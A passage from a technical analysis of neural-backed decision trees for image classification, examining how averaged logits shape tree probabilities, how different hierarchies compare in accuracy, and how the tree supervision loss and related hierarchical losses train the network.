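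The tree therefore adds no parameters. The same weights can be used for a flat classifier or a tree, and switching hierarchies only changes which logits are averaged together. A hierarchy also works with a network that someone else hosts, as long as the service returns logits, but building an induced hierarchy requires the weights.

### What the averaging changes

Suppose that each node's score were instead the logarithm of the summed exponentials of its leaves' logits, usually called the log-sum-exp:

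sᵢ = log Σₖ exp(zₖ), summing over the classes k in L(i)

The exponential of this score is the sum of exp(zₖ) over the node's leaves. A softmax over the children of node i then gives child j the probability

p(j | i) = [sum of exp(zₖ) over L(j)] / [sum of exp(zₖ) over L(i)]

When the decision probabilities along a path are multiplied, the numerator of each cancels the denominator of the next, leaving only the last numerator and the first denominator. The result is exp(zₖ) divided by the sum over all classes, which is exactly the flat softmax. This is true of every tree, however it groups the classes. *United We Learn Better* (2021) relies on the same fact when it computes a parent class's probability by adding the flat softmax probabilities of its children.

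So anyone can draw a tree over an ordinary classifier and label each branch with a correct probability, even though the classifier never made any of those decisions. Economists have long used models with this structure to describe how people choose among alternatives. In *Nested logit*, Hess (2026) warns against reading the tree as a sequence of decisions, because multiplying probabilities along it is a mathematical property of a model that still describes a single choice. In an NBDT, the tree has its own effect only because the score is an average.

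The exact difference between the two scores for a group of n classes is

log Σₖ exp(zₖ) − (1/n) · Σₖ zₖ = log n + D, where D = (1/n) · Σₖ log(1 / (n · qₖ))

and qₖ is the probability that class k would get from a softmax within the group. D is zero when all logits in the group are equal and grows as they spread apart. The average therefore leaves out two things that the flat softmax takes into account, the size of the group and the lead of its best member.

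Ignoring the number of classes in each subtree favours classes near the root. If all logits are equal, the flat softmax gives each of K classes a probability of 1/K, whereas a binary NBDT gives a probability of 2⁻ᵈ to a leaf d steps below the root. With ten classes, a class attached directly to the root would start at 50% instead of 10%.

Averaging the logits in each group can reverse a prediction because it hides the lead of the group's best class. If the logits are 5 for cat, −1 for dog, 4 for ship and 4 for plane, their exponentials are 148.4, 0.37, 54.6 and 54.6, and the flat softmax gives cat about 58%. In a tree that splits animals from vehicles, the animal score is (5 − 1)/2 = 2 and the vehicle score is (4 + 4)/2 = 4, so the root gives vehicle 88% and animal 12%. The animal node then gives cat 99.8% of the animal probability, which leaves cat with only about 12% overall.

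With log-sum-exp scores, animal would get 5.00 and vehicle 4.69. The root would then give animal 57.7%, and cat would return to its original 58%. Both groups have two classes, so log n cancels at the root and the reversal comes entirely from D, which is 2.31 for cat and dog and zero for ship and plane.

The grouping matters just as much. If cat shares a parent with ship, and dog with plane, the same four logits give cat a clear win:

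| Class | Logit | Flat softmax | Tree with cat and dog together | Tree with cat and ship together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 5 | 57.5% | 11.9% | 69.6% |
| Dog | −1 | 0.1% | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Ship | 4 | 21.2% | 44.0% | 25.6% |
| Plane | 4 | 21.2% | 44.0% | 4.7% |

The sensible tree does worse here because it scores the animal branch by averaging the cat and dog logits. The cat logit is high, but the very low dog logit pulls the average down. If the dog logit fell further, to −3, the flat probability of cat would hardly change, but the tree's would drop to 4.7%.

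The economists' models do not behave this way. In the form that Hess recommends, a group passes the score λ · log Σₖ exp(Vₖ / λ) to its parent, where Vₖ is the utility of alternative k and λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the group has no effect and merges into its parent, and as λ approaches 0 the score approaches the utility of the best alternative. Making dog less attractive cannot make cat less likely at any λ in that range.

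Averaging has two advantages. An average of logits is linear in the features, so the boundary between two children is flat and each decision is an oblique split, whereas comparing log-sum-exp scores would usually give a curved boundary. With averaging, a node also scores well only when the picture resembles its classes in general, which is closer to what people mean by a concept such as "animal".

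Training with a flat softmax does little to produce logits of this kind. Once the cat logit is well ahead, changing the dog logit from 2 to −3 hardly affects the cross-entropy loss. Attaching the tree to a network trained without it therefore lowers accuracy.

Clustering reduces the problem from the start. The logits of two classes differ by ⟨wₐ − w_b, x⟩, which can't exceed ‖wₐ − w_b‖ · ‖x‖, so classes with similar weight vectors get similar logits for every picture, which keeps D small. An induced hierarchy groups such classes, so it suits the averaging rule better than a tree from an outside source, whether or not its groups make sense to a person. The guarantee is only approximate because the clustering ignores differences in the vectors' lengths.

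### Induced trees against other trees

Wan and colleagues compared the induced hierarchy with three alternatives, using ResNet18 as the backbone throughout. The figures are test accuracies:

| Source of the tree | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (flat softmax) | 94.97% | 75.92% | 64.13% |
| Induced hierarchy | 94.82% | 77.09% | 64.23% |
| WordNet | 94.37% | 74.08% | 60.26% |
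| Information gain | 93.97% | 64.45% | 52.09% |
| OC1 | 94.33% | 38.67% | 15.63% |

The choice of hierarchy hardly affects accuracy on ten classes, but on 100 and 200 classes only the induced hierarchy is about as accurate as the flat softmax. An appendix to the paper gives the NBDT's TinyImageNet accuracy as 63.77% instead of 64.23%, which would put it slightly behind the original network but still well ahead of the other trees.

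WordNet is a database that arranges nouns by meaning. Wan and colleagues argue that it groups classes by concept, whereas a network has to tell them apart by appearance. WordNet places bird closer to cat than to plane because birds and cats are both animals, but in photographs birds and planes both tend to appear against the sky. Grouping bird with cat therefore puts classes with dissimilar weight vectors under one node, and averaging works worst when the vectors are dissimilar.

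*Integrating domain knowledge* (2018) found that adding hierarchical information sped up early training on all three of its datasets and improved final accuracy on ImageNet and NABirds, but not on CIFAR100. It suggests the same gap between meaning and appearance as one cause of the CIFAR100 result, along with the small size of the pictures and possible errors in matching the labels to an external hierarchy by hand. Matching errors are unlikely to explain the result on TinyImageNet, where the WordNet tree did worst relative to the induced one, because that dataset's classes come from ImageNet, whose labels derive from WordNet.

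The other two rows of the table do not isolate the effect of the hierarchy, because in both, the decision rules, the way the tree gets its weights and the treatment of uncertainty change along with the grouping. The information-gain figures are identical to those of the classic decision tree on the network's features, which makes hard splits and may spread one class over many leaves. OC1 also finds its own split weights.

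Wan and colleagues attribute the poor results of these data-driven trees to overfitting. This is plausible because greedy trees fit their lower nodes to few examples, but we can't tell from test accuracy alone whether the trees overfit or the search found bad splits. Either could explain OC1's near-collapse on 200 classes. Neither row shows how much of the NBDT's advantage comes from the induced grouping.

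Only the WordNet row comes close to answering that question, with a gap of 0.45 percentage points on CIFAR10, 3.0 on CIFAR100 and 4.0 on TinyImageNet. Tree shape may still partly confound this comparison. WordNet allows any number of children per node, so the trees can differ in shape as well as in grouping, and shape alone affects the probabilities when scores are averaged.

### Trees built from a network's mistakes

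Kang and Lin keep the NBDT's decisions and training but build the tree from the classes that a network confuses, without looking at its weights. They count how often the network labels class i as class j, divide by the number of pictures of class i, and average the two directions:

S = ½ (M̂ + M̂ᵀ)

Here M̂ is the matrix of confusion rates and M̂ᵀ is its transpose. Two classes merge if their similarity is at least as high as either one's similarity to any other class, within a small tolerance. If all members of a larger set are similar enough to each other, they merge in one step, so a node can have three or more children. The similarity of two merged groups is the average over their members, and merging repeats until only the root remains.

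Kang and Lin put these trees in place of the induced ones and fine-tuned the networks in the same way. They took the NBDT results from Wan and colleagues:

| Backbone and dataset | Induced hierarchy | Tree from confusions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR10 | 94.82% | 95.03% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR100 | 77.09% | 76.16% |
| WideResNet28, CIFAR10 | 97.55% | 97.71% |
| WideResNet28, CIFAR100 | 82.97% | 83.22% |

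The confusion tree did better in three of four cases, but three of the four differences are a quarter of a point or less, and all are small compared with the gaps in the earlier table. Clustering the weights is evidently not the only workable way to find out which classes a network treats as similar. Kang and Lin also define the confusion counts on test images, so those images may have slightly influenced the trees whose accuracy they were then used to measure.

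The method needs the network's errors but not access to its weights, which is useful for a closed model. If the network never confuses a class with any other, that class goes directly under the root, and its position doesn't show which classes it resembles. A network with 97.6% accuracy makes only about 240 errors on CIFAR10's 10,000 test images, and these are the only data for comparing 45 pairs of classes. The tree also depends on how the errors are used. When Kang and Lin applied an older method, which compares whole rows of the confusion matrix by distance, to ResNet10, they got a tree they found hard to justify.

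### Rebuilding the tree during training

The standard procedure is to train a network to completion, build the tree, and then usually train the network again from scratch with the tree in place. Wan and colleagues tested whether one training run could be enough. They built the hierarchy from the partly trained weights of a ResNet18 and rebuilt it at regular intervals. From then on, training included a loss based on the tree's path probabilities. A full run lasted 200 epochs (passes through the training data).

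| Rebuilding schedule | NBDT, CIFAR10 | NBDT, CIFAR100 | Same network run flat, CIFAR100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs 67–120, every 10 | 94.88% | 76.04% | 76.56% |
| Epochs 90–140, every 10 | 94.29% | 75.44% | 76.29% |
| Epochs 90–140, every 20 | 94.52% | 75.08% | 76.11% |
| Once, at epoch 120 | 94.52% | 74.97% | 75.88% |
| Tree from a fully trained network | 94.82% | 77.09% | 76.96% |

The earliest schedule did best, and it matched the standard procedure on CIFAR10. On CIFAR100 it fell about one point short but still slightly beat the original network's 75.92%. Wan and colleagues conclude that fully trained weights remain preferable. Someone who can train only once would lose little accuracy on these datasets.

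Two of the paper's claims about this experiment go further than its results support. The paper recommends building hierarchies "early and often", but rebuilding every 20 epochs gave a better CIFAR10 result than rebuilding every 10, so the evidence supports only "early". It also says that the original network reliably improves when run flat. On CIFAR100 that network gained up to 0.6 points, but the last of the four schedules made it slightly worse, and on CIFAR10 no schedule raised it above its original 94.97%.

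### How the tree depends on the network

An induced hierarchy comes from one network's weights, so a different backbone can give a different tree. In Wan and colleagues' comparison of two networks trained on CIFAR10, the tree from WideResNet28x10, which has 97.62% accuracy, separates all animals from all vehicles. The tree from ResNet10, which has 93.64% accuracy, groups frog, cat and airplane together. Wan and colleagues believe that more accurate networks arrange their class vectors in a way that makes more visual sense. If so, a more accurate network would also be easier to interpret, and a weak network's tree should not be used to explain a strong one.

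Two networks are weak evidence for that view, and a result from Kang and Lin complicates it. Their confusion-based tree for ResNet10 was identical to the induced hierarchy of the much stronger WideResNet28, so the weaker network's mistakes followed a sensible pattern even though the clustering of its weights did not. Someone whose induced hierarchy looks odd could build a confusion tree from the same network before concluding that the network has learned nothing about the groups.

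Trees also differ between backbones on a much larger problem. *Evaluating Hierarchy-Aware Deep Learning for the Recognition of Tironian Notes* (2026) builds trees for a Latin shorthand with thousands of signs by clustering visual features. The tree from ResNet18 has 108 nodes at the top level and 182 at the fourth. Trees from three newer backbones each have 40 nodes at the top level, but 58, 7 and 8 at the fourth. The paper also tests models on one shared tree, taken from ResNet18, so that backbones can be compared without changing the tree.

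Long training may create a different problem. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) reports that when training continues after a network has almost stopped making errors on its training data, the class weight vectors approach equal lengths and equal angles to one another. In the limit, the cosine between any two of K class vectors is −1/(K − 1), which is −0.11 for ten classes and −0.01 for 100. All pairs would then be equally close, so the clustering would have no basis for merging cat with dog before cat with truck.

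Real networks only approach this state, and the results on CIFAR100 suggest that enough differences remain between the class weight vectors to build a useful tree. But the clustering always returns a tree, even when those differences are tiny. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (2026) tracks how widely the cosines between these vectors vary, for a different purpose. The same measurement would take little compute here, and a very narrow spread would warn that chance variation in training may have determined the merges.

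There is only indirect evidence on whether two training runs of the same network give the same tree. Abel, Steindl and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Manifold of Neural Networks Using Diffusion Geometry*, trained 200 networks for each of three architectures, varying the learning rate and other settings. They clustered each network's internal representations of the same 100 test images and compared the groupings, which tended to be similar among accurate networks and to differ among weak ones. Among networks with more than 93% accuracy, the distances between the ten classes were also nearly identical from one network to the next.

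This result is less reassuring than it looks, because all networks of one architecture started from the same initial weights, and the ResNets had only two further epochs of training after a shared pretraining. The experiment therefore doesn't test the effect of random initialization, the most obvious source of variation. *Probing clustering in neural network representations* (2023) does test this, and finds that networks trained from different random seeds assign images to clusters very inconsistently, even when the clusterings match the true labels about equally well.

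Neither experiment clusters class weight vectors. Each class vector reflects thousands of training images, so a tree of classes may well be more stable than a clustering of single images. Anyone who plans to show the tree to users can check its stability by training the network from several seeds, cutting each resulting tree into the same number of groups, and comparing the groupings with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement.

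### Random trees as a control

Any tree might improve accuracy, so higher accuracy with a tree does not prove that its grouping is meaningful. Wan and colleagues did not include a random tree when they compared hierarchies, but other researchers have used random trees as a control on other models.

Helm, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing a hierarchy for multi-class classification problems*, used forests of decision trees instead of a neural network and trained them on a tenth of the data. On CIFAR100, a forest with no hierarchy reached 27.1% accuracy. A two-level hierarchy built by clustering the class averages raised this to 51.0%, and the dataset's own superclasses raised it to 52.9%. A random grouping reached 40.3%, so more than half of the gain came from having any hierarchy at all. On a dataset of chest X-rays, none of the hierarchies made a noticeable difference.

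The gain from a random grouping probably would not carry over to an NBDT. Helm and colleagues trained a separate forest for each group, and splitting a 100-class problem into smaller ones can help a weak classifier even when the groups are arbitrary. An NBDT has no separately trained model for each group, and averaging the logits of unrelated classes is harmful unless further training compensates.

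In some methods, a wrong hierarchy clearly lowers accuracy. *SEAL* (2025) trains a network to sort images into known and newly discovered classes, with the help of coarse labels. On a dataset of bird species, replacing half of the coarse labels with random ones cut accuracy from 66.2% to 51.2%, and replacing all of them cut it to 30.3%. Accuracy also fell with cars and aircraft.

Results can also vary greatly between random trees. *Leveraging Hierarchical Structures for Few-Shot Musical Instrument Recognition* (2021) compared ten of them with a standard classification of instruments. The model trained on the best random tree performed about as well as the one trained on the standard classification, while the model trained on the worst did significantly worse than a model with no hierarchy. Even with the best random tree, the model's mistakes were much more serious when measured by that tree,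 which suggests that it had not learned the arbitrary groups in a way that carried over to new instruments.

*Making Better Mistakes* (2019) found a similar split between accuracy and meaning in image classification. With a random hierarchy, the network's errors were much further from the correct class in the tree than with the real hierarchy, but in several settings it made fewer errors overall. The paper speculates that a hierarchy tied to the visual world stops a network from exploiting accidental correlations that would lower its error rate.

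A fair control for an NBDT would keep the shape of the induced hierarchy, shuffle the classes among its leaves several times, and retrain the network with each shuffled tree. This would separate the effect of the grouping from the effects of the tree's shape and the extra training. Even if a shuffled tree matched the induced one in accuracy, the induced tree would be more useful, because a person can follow a decision between animals and vehicles but not one between two arbitrary lists of classes.

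## Training with a loss that rewards correct high-level decisions

A trained network loses accuracy when it predicts through an induced hierarchy, even though the tree uses the network's own weights. With ResNet18, Wan and colleagues measured a drop from 75.92% to 61.93% on CIFAR100 and from 64.13% to 45.51% on TinyImageNet, but a drop of only about half a percentage point on CIFAR10. To fix this, they trained the network again with an extra loss term, the tree supervision loss.

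### Why separating classes does not separate groups

With a flat softmax and cross-entropy, the derivative of the loss with respect to class k's logit is pₖ − yₖ, where pₖ is the predicted probability of class k and yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Gradient descent therefore raises the correct class's logit and lowers each of the others in proportion to that class's predicted probability, regardless of which classes belong together.

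Suppose the logits in the earlier example (5 for cat, −1 for dog, and 4 each for ship and plane) came from a picture of a cat. The low dog logit made the tree choose vehicle, but the slope of the loss with respect to that logit is practically zero, so ordinary training does almost nothing to raise it.

Wan and colleagues illustrate the same problem with four classes of points on a plane. Each class forms its own cluster, but the tree pairs classes that lie far apart, so every point in class 4 is closer to the average of the wrong pair than to the average of its own. The root would send all of class 4 to the wrong branch unless training moved the points a long way. If the tree pairs neighbouring classes instead, the root separates the same points by a wide margin. An induced hierarchy pairs neighbours, so training has less to correct, but the 14-point drop on CIFAR100 shows that some correction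 is still needed.

### The tree supervision loss

The full training loss at epoch t is

L = βₜ · CrossEntropy(flat softmax, label) + ωₜ · CrossEntropy(path probabilities, label)

The second term is the soft tree supervision loss, which is a cross-entropy. Since the label is a single class y, it equals −log p(y), where p(y) is the path probability of the correct leaf. The weights βₜ and ωₜ change during training.

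The averaging of logits determines how this term changes the network. If node i lies on the correct path and class k is one of the leaves below its child j, the decision at node i adds this much to the slope for class k's logit:

(p(j | i) − 1) / |L(j)| if j is the correct child, and p(j | i) / |L(j)| if it is not

|L(j)| is the number of leaves below j, so all the leaves in a group get an equal share of the group's slope. For the picture of the cat, the two losses have these slopes:

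| Class | Logit | Slope of the flat loss | Slope of the tree loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 5 | −0.425 | −0.443 |
| Dog | −1 | 0.001 | −0.438 |
| Ship | 4 | 0.212 | 0.440 |
| Plane | 4 | 0.212 | 0.440 |

With the tree loss, training on a picture of a cat raises the dog logit almost as much as the cat logit. This adds a little of the picture's feature vector to the weight vector for dog. Over many pictures of many animals, such updates should add the features that animals share to every animal's weight vector, which is how the loss could teach the network a concept such as "animal". The loss at the decision between cat and dog pushes the dog logit down, but only slightly, because the tree already gives the correct branch a probability of 99.8%.

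Wan and colleagues also define a hard form, with one cross-entropy for each inner node:

L_hard = (1/N) · Σᵢ CrossEntropy(p(· | i), correct child of i), summing over the N inner nodes

Nodes off the correct path have no correct child and so no loss. Wan and colleagues describe the hard form as a variant of hierarchical softmax, which has a separate softmax at each node of a tree. According to *Classification with Costly Features in Hierarchical Deep Sets* (2019), the technique comes from natural language processing, where its main advantage was speed, because a program that follows one path needs only the probabilities at the nodes it visits. *Effectiveness of Hierarchical Softmax in Large Scale Classification Tasks* (2018) describes a binary version in which a vocabulary of V words has V − 1 inner nodes, each with its own output vector, and the words have none. In an NBDT, only the classes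 have their own vectors, and each node's vector is an average of those below it, so training a node always changes the vectors of the classes below it.

### The published recipe

Wan and colleagues train in this order:

1. Train the network normally and build the induced hierarchy from its final weights.
2. Train it again from scratch with both terms in the loss. If the network's original accuracy proves impossible to reproduce, fine-tune the existing weights instead. They did this for WideResNet, starting at a learning rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1.
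3. Start ωₜ at zero and raise it linearly, to 0.5 on CIFAR10 and CIFAR100 and to 5 on TinyImageNet and ImageNet. Lower βₜ linearly over the same period.

The tree term starts at zero because the class weights are close to random at first, so their averages mean nothing. Wan and colleagues found that a tree loss at that stage slows learning.

The final weights in step 3 come from the paper's main text, but an appendix gives 1 for the CIFAR datasets and 10 for the other two. The same sentence appears in the supplement to the first preprint, which used a constant weight. The appendix therefore probably describes the older method, so 0.5 and 5 are the better final weights to try first when reproducing the growing schedule.

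Training on the two CIFAR datasets and TinyImageNet uses stochastic gradient descent with a momentum of 0.9 and lasts 200 epochs. The batch size is 512 images for CIFAR and 128 for TinyImageNet. The learning rate starts at 0.1 and falls by 90% at each of two points, three sevenths and five sevenths of the way through training (about epochs 86 and 143). The tree weight on CIFAR has reached only 0.21 by epoch 86, so the tree term has its greatest weight after the learning rate has already dropped.

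Two of the printed settings look like mistakes. The paper gives the weight decay as 5⁻⁴, which is 0.0016, but the usual value is 5 × 10⁻⁴. On ImageNet, the learning rate starts at 0.064 and decays "by 97%" every 2.4 epochs. Taken literally, this would leave less than a thousandth of the initial rate after five epochs, so "by 97%" presumably means multiplying by 0.97.

### How much the loss helps

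Wan and colleagues compared four ways of training ResNet18, each time predicting with soft inference:

| Training | CIFAR100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| No tree loss | 61.93% | 45.51% |
| Hierarchical softmax | 74.09% | 61.12% |
| Tree supervision loss, constant weight | 74.92% | 62.74% |
| Tree supervision loss, growing weight | 77.09% | 64.23% |

Most of the improvement comes from training the tree's decisions at all, since hierarchical softmax alone gives about four fifths of the total gain on both datasets. The tree supervision loss, whose weight grows during training, adds another three points.

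The growing weight accounts for much of those three points. On CIFAR100, the constant-weight version beats hierarchical softmax by 0.83 points, and increasing the weight during training adds another 2.17. On TinyImageNet, the gains are 1.62 and 1.49 points, though the second drops to 1.03 with the lower final accuracy of 63.77% given in the appendix. The appendix also lists the CIFAR100 gap between the tree supervision loss and hierarchical softmax as 1.83 points, but the two accuracies beside it differ by 3.00.

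The schedule changed several things at once, so the comparison does not show which change helped. If the constant weights were 1 and 10, as in the preprint, the growing schedule gives the tree term a quarter of its constant weight on average, applies most of that weight late in training, and reduces the weight on the ordinary loss.

### Testing the explanation

Wan and colleagues explain their advantage over hierarchical softmax by the form of the loss. In their view, cross-entropy on path probabilities gives disproportionate weight to decisions early in the hierarchy, whereas hierarchical softmax does not. But a path probability is a product, and the logarithm of a product is a sum:

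−log p(y) = Σᵢ −log p(next node on the path to y | i), summing over the inner nodes i on that path

Each term on the right is the cross-entropy of one decision on the correct path, with a weight of 1. The sum is also the loss that hierarchical softmax normally minimises, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct class. One of the paper's diagrams shows a path with decision probabilities of 0.6 and 0.7. The soft loss is −log 0.42 = 0.87, and the two node losses, 0.51 and 0.36, add up to the same number. The soft loss therefore favours early decisions no more than ordinary hierarchical softmax does.

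Early decisions get more examples. A picture trains every node on its correct path, even if the tree would have sent it elsewhere. CIFAR100 has 500 training pictures per class, so all 50,000 pictures train the root, while only 1,000 train a node that separates two single classes. But the lower levels have many more nodes, and each picture contributes one term to the loss for each level on its path, so all levels count equally down to the point where the shorter paths end.

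For the class weights, dividing the gradient among leaves offsets the root's larger number of examples. In a balanced binary tree with 128 classes, each child of the root has 64 leaves. If the root and a node just above the leaves have the same error on a picture, each leaf's gradient from the root is 1/64 of its gradient from the lower node. The root is also trained on 64 times as many pictures, so the two effects cancel over a full pass through the data.

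The backbone, however, receives a gradient that is not divided among the leaves. At each node, the gradient with respect to the features is the probability-weighted average of the children's vectors minus the vector of the correct child. Every image therefore trains the backbone to make the root decision correctly, but only a few train it to make any one decision at the bottom. This may well help a network learn broad groups, though the same happens with hierarchical softmax.

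### Where the difference could come from

The hierarchical softmax in the comparison was the hard form, which divides by the number of all inner nodes (99 for CIFAR100) and not by the number on the path. If the code follows the printed formula, a weight of 10 gives each decision on the path a weight of only 10/99, or about 0.1, compared with 1 in the soft form. The first preprint includes a test of the hard form with different weights. The table shows the tree's accuracy with hard inference, with the soft form at constant weight added for comparison:

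| Loss | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard form, weight 0.5 | 94.50% | 66.84% | 43.05% |
| Hard form, weight 1 | 94.06% | 69.49% | 58.25% |
| Hard form, weight 10 | 93.94% | 73.23% | 56.25% |
| Hard form, weight 100 | 92.28% | 72.05% | 58.89% |
| Soft form, constant weight | 94.50% | 74.29% | 61.60% |

The later comparison under hard inference lists hierarchical softmax at 93.94%, 73.23% and 58.89%, which are the results here for weights of 10, 10 and 100. So the baseline apparently used only constant weights, and on CIFAR10 it did not use the best one. With a weight of 0.5, it would have tied with the soft form there.

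Wan and colleagues conclude from the preprint's test that the method tolerates a weight that is off by a factor of ten. But the tree's accuracy on CIFAR100 rose by almost four points between weights of 1 and 10, which does not fit that conclusion.

In the same table, a hard weight of 100 on CIFAR100, divided by 99 nodes, is almost equal to the soft form's weight of 1, so the two losses should be nearly identical. However, the hard form reaches 72.05% accuracy and the soft form 74.29%. On CIFAR10, with nine inner nodes, a hard weight of 10 is also close to a soft weight of 1, and the hard form is again less accurate, by 0.56 points. The smaller gap could be chance, but a gap of more than two points suggests that the code for the two forms does not compute the same thing.

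One possible reason is the order of averaging. The code might first average each node's loss over the pictures that reach it, then average over the nodes. In a batch of 512 pictures from CIFAR100, about ten reach a node that separates two classes. Those ten would together count as much as all 512 at the root, which would tilt the hard form heavily towards late decisions. The paper's claim that the soft form gives early decisions more weight than its baseline does would then be correct, but because of the averaging rather than the use of path probabilities.

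Another possibility is a second softmax. The authors' software package has a page on PyPI, the public index of Python software. In its usage example, the user passes an existing loss function to a wrapper called SoftTreeSupLoss, which adds the tree term. PyTorch, the library that the package is built on, documents its standard cross-entropy as expecting raw logits, because the function applies a softmax itself. Logarithms of path probabilities are a safe input, since a softmax turns them back into the same probabilities. If the function receives the path probabilities themselves, it treats them as logits and computes

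L = −log [exp(p(y)) / Σₖ exp(p(k))]

Even a perfect prediction then has a loss of 1.46 with 10 classes and 3.62 with 100. A completely confident wrong prediction has a loss exactly 1 higher, whereas the true loss has no upper limit. With many classes, this formula is close to a constant minus p(y), so each picture's gradient is roughly p(y) times what it should be. A picture whose correct leaf has a path probability of 1% would have about a hundredth of the influence it should have on the tree. The soft form would therefore be a different loss from hierarchical softmax and would largely ignore the pictures the tree gets most wrong.

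The usage example does not show which input the wrapper passes on, but a single call can determine this. If the tree weight is 1 and the logits make every correct decision practically certain, such as 1,000 for the correct class and 0 for the others in a ten-class tree, the total loss should be zero. A loss of 1.46 would mean that there is a second softmax.

### Losses that weight the levels or soften the labels

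*Making Better Mistakes*, by Bertinetto and colleagues, proposes a loss that really does favour early decisions. Their hierarchical cross-entropy is

L = −Σₗ λₗ · log p(C⁽ˡ⁾ | C⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾)

where C⁽⁰⁾ is the correct class, C⁽¹⁾ its parent and so on up to the root. The weight λₗ is largest for the decision at the root and shrinks exponentially towards the leaf, at a rate α. With α = 0.5, each decision counts for 61% as much as the one above it. The probability of a group is the sum of its classes' flat softmax probabilities, so with equal weights everything cancels and only the ordinary cross-entropy remains.

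The supplement to *Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity* (2022) derives another way to write this loss, as a weighted sum of cross-entropies at the different levels. If CEₗ is the cross-entropy for naming the correct ancestor at level l, then

L = λ₀ · CE₀ + Σₗ (λₗ − λₗ₋₁) · CEₗ, summing over the levels between the class and the root

The weights increase towards the root, so every coefficient is positive, and putting probability on the right group lowers the loss even when the network picks the wrong class within that group.

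Training with hierarchical cross-entropy still differs from training an NBDT. For the picture of the cat, the slope for the dog logit stays within about 0.001 of zero at both levels, because cat alone gives the animal group nearly all of its probability. Hierarchical cross-entropy rewards a high total probability for the group, while the tree supervision loss rewards a high average logit. A network trained with hierarchical cross-entropy might therefore do badly with a tree that averages logits.

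Bertinetto and colleagues also propose soft labels, which change the target instead of the prediction. For a picture of class C, the target probability of class A is

y(A) = exp(−β · d(A, C)) / Σ_B exp(−β · d(B, C))

Here d is the height of the lowest node that two classes share, divided by the height of the tree, and β is a constant that controls how sharp the target is. Suppose cat and dog share a parent, and truck joins them at the root. With β = 4, the target for a picture of a dog is 86.7% dog, 11.7% cat and 1.6% truck. A network that gives dog 25.9%, cat 70.5% and truck 3.5% has a loss of 1.27. If it swaps the probabilities of cat and truck, its loss rises to 1.57, although ordinary cross-entropy would stay the same. Bertinetto and colleagues report that their two losses outperformed earlier methods on several metrics, on large datasets drawn from ImageNet and from photographs of wild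 species.

*When Labels Have Structure* (2026) uses a hierarchy-aware cross-entropy that both aggregates the predicted probabilities and smooths the target along the class hierarchy. The paper argues that neither change makes a proper hierarchical loss by itself if the labels name only leaf classes. Aggregation alone is not enough because the cross-entropy with an unsmoothed leaf label never uses the totals for the parents. When the whole network was trained, the loss gave higher accuracy than ordinary cross-entropy in 15 of 18 combinations of architecture and dataset, with an average gain of 4.66%. This evidence is broader than the NBDT ablation, but it comes from networks that classify in one step, so it is only weak evidence on whether a tree of averaged logits would gain as much.

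### Superclass labels as extra supervision

A simpler approach is to have the network predict the superclass as a separate task. *Hierarchical Classification for Improved Histopathology Image Analysis* (2026) does this for microscope slides of stomach biopsies, where "fundic gland polyp" is one of the fine classes under "benign". Its loss has four parts:

L = L_CE + L_Con + L_Int + L_GCE

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy, applied separately to the coarse and fine labels. The second rewards agreement between the two levels, the third controls distances within and between classes, and the fourth is cross-entropy within groups. The paper adds the last three because the first doesn't account for how the classes are related.

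If an NBDT were trained with a separate superclass output, the network could learn to tell animals from vehicles using only that output's weights, while the averages of its fine-class weights remained useless as node vectors. The tree supervision loss avoids this by training the averages that the tree will use.

*HCL-FF* applies superclass targets inside the network, training each layer with its own objective instead of passing gradients back from the output. Early layers are trained on broad groups of CIFAR10 classes and deeper layers on finer ones. As intended, the first five layers of its shallow network did well on the broadest groups and poorly on single classes. Some competing methods had higher fine-grained accuracy in the early layers but were worse at the broad groups. So a network can make high-level decisions before it can make detailed ones, although the results do not show that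 ordinary backpropagation would benefit from such targets.

Superclass labels are also useful when finer labels are unavailable. *H²EDL* (2026) tests this on DERM12345, a skin lesion image dataset, by replacing 25%, 50% or 75% of the training labels with their superclass. Its method estimates how much evidence there is for each class and lets a class's ancestors limit its score. It outperformed the alternatives at all three percentages, but it also did so with full labels, so its lead alone does not show that it copes better with coarse ones. To test that, the paper compares how far each method's score drops from its score with full labels.

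The same study separately examines the kind of mistakes that remain, measuring how often a wrong answer still has the correct ancestor and how deep in the tree the first wrong turn comes. Mistaking one type of mole for another counts the same in ordinary accuracy as calling a melanoma benign, but the second mistake is far more dangerous. No method reduced the number of errors that came from wrong coarse decisions, so the methods could differ only in the kind of error they made. On both datasets, limiting each class by its ancestors helped keep errors within the right group.

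An NBDT could use coarse labels without any new mechanism. For a picture labelled only "animal", the sum of node losses stops at the animal node, and the loss is −log p(animal). This loss trains the decisions above that node but not the ones below it, which choose among animals.

### Penalties for unbalanced branches

Frosst and Hinton's tree had to discover its own groups, and their penalty for lopsided splits is

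C = −λ · Σᵢ ½ [log αᵢ + log(1 − αᵢ)]

αᵢ is the average probability that node i sends an input to one particular side, with each input weighted by its probability of reaching the node. Before multiplying by λ, the penalty is 0.69 for an even split, 1.20 for a 90:10 split and 2.31 for a 99:1 split. λ halves at each level down the tree because an uneven split may be appropriate at a node that receives only a few classes.

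*Taxonomic Networks* (2025) uses a similar idea for trees in which every node has its own classifier. It measures how far the use of the nodes at each level l is from uniform:

C = Σₗ D_KL(Aₗ ‖ Uₗ)

Uₗ gives each of the 2ˡ nodes the same share, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match. The paper gives the total loss as the cross-entropy minus λC. With a positive λ, that would reward unbalanced branches, the opposite of the stated aim, so the sign is probably a misprint. The paper also defines Aₗ by applying a softmax to each node's total over the examples, so a split of 52 examples to 48 becomes 98% to 2%. Dividing the totals by their sum would give the actual shares.

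Neither penalty suits an NBDT. The class hierarchy already fixes where each class should go, so the tree supervision loss penalizes a node that sends everything one way. The correct split is also often uneven. CIFAR10 has six animal classes and four vehicle classes, and if a tree attaches one class directly to the root, the root should send 90% of the pictures to the other side. A balance penalty would push the root towards wrong decisions.

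## Making predictions when some decisions are uncertain

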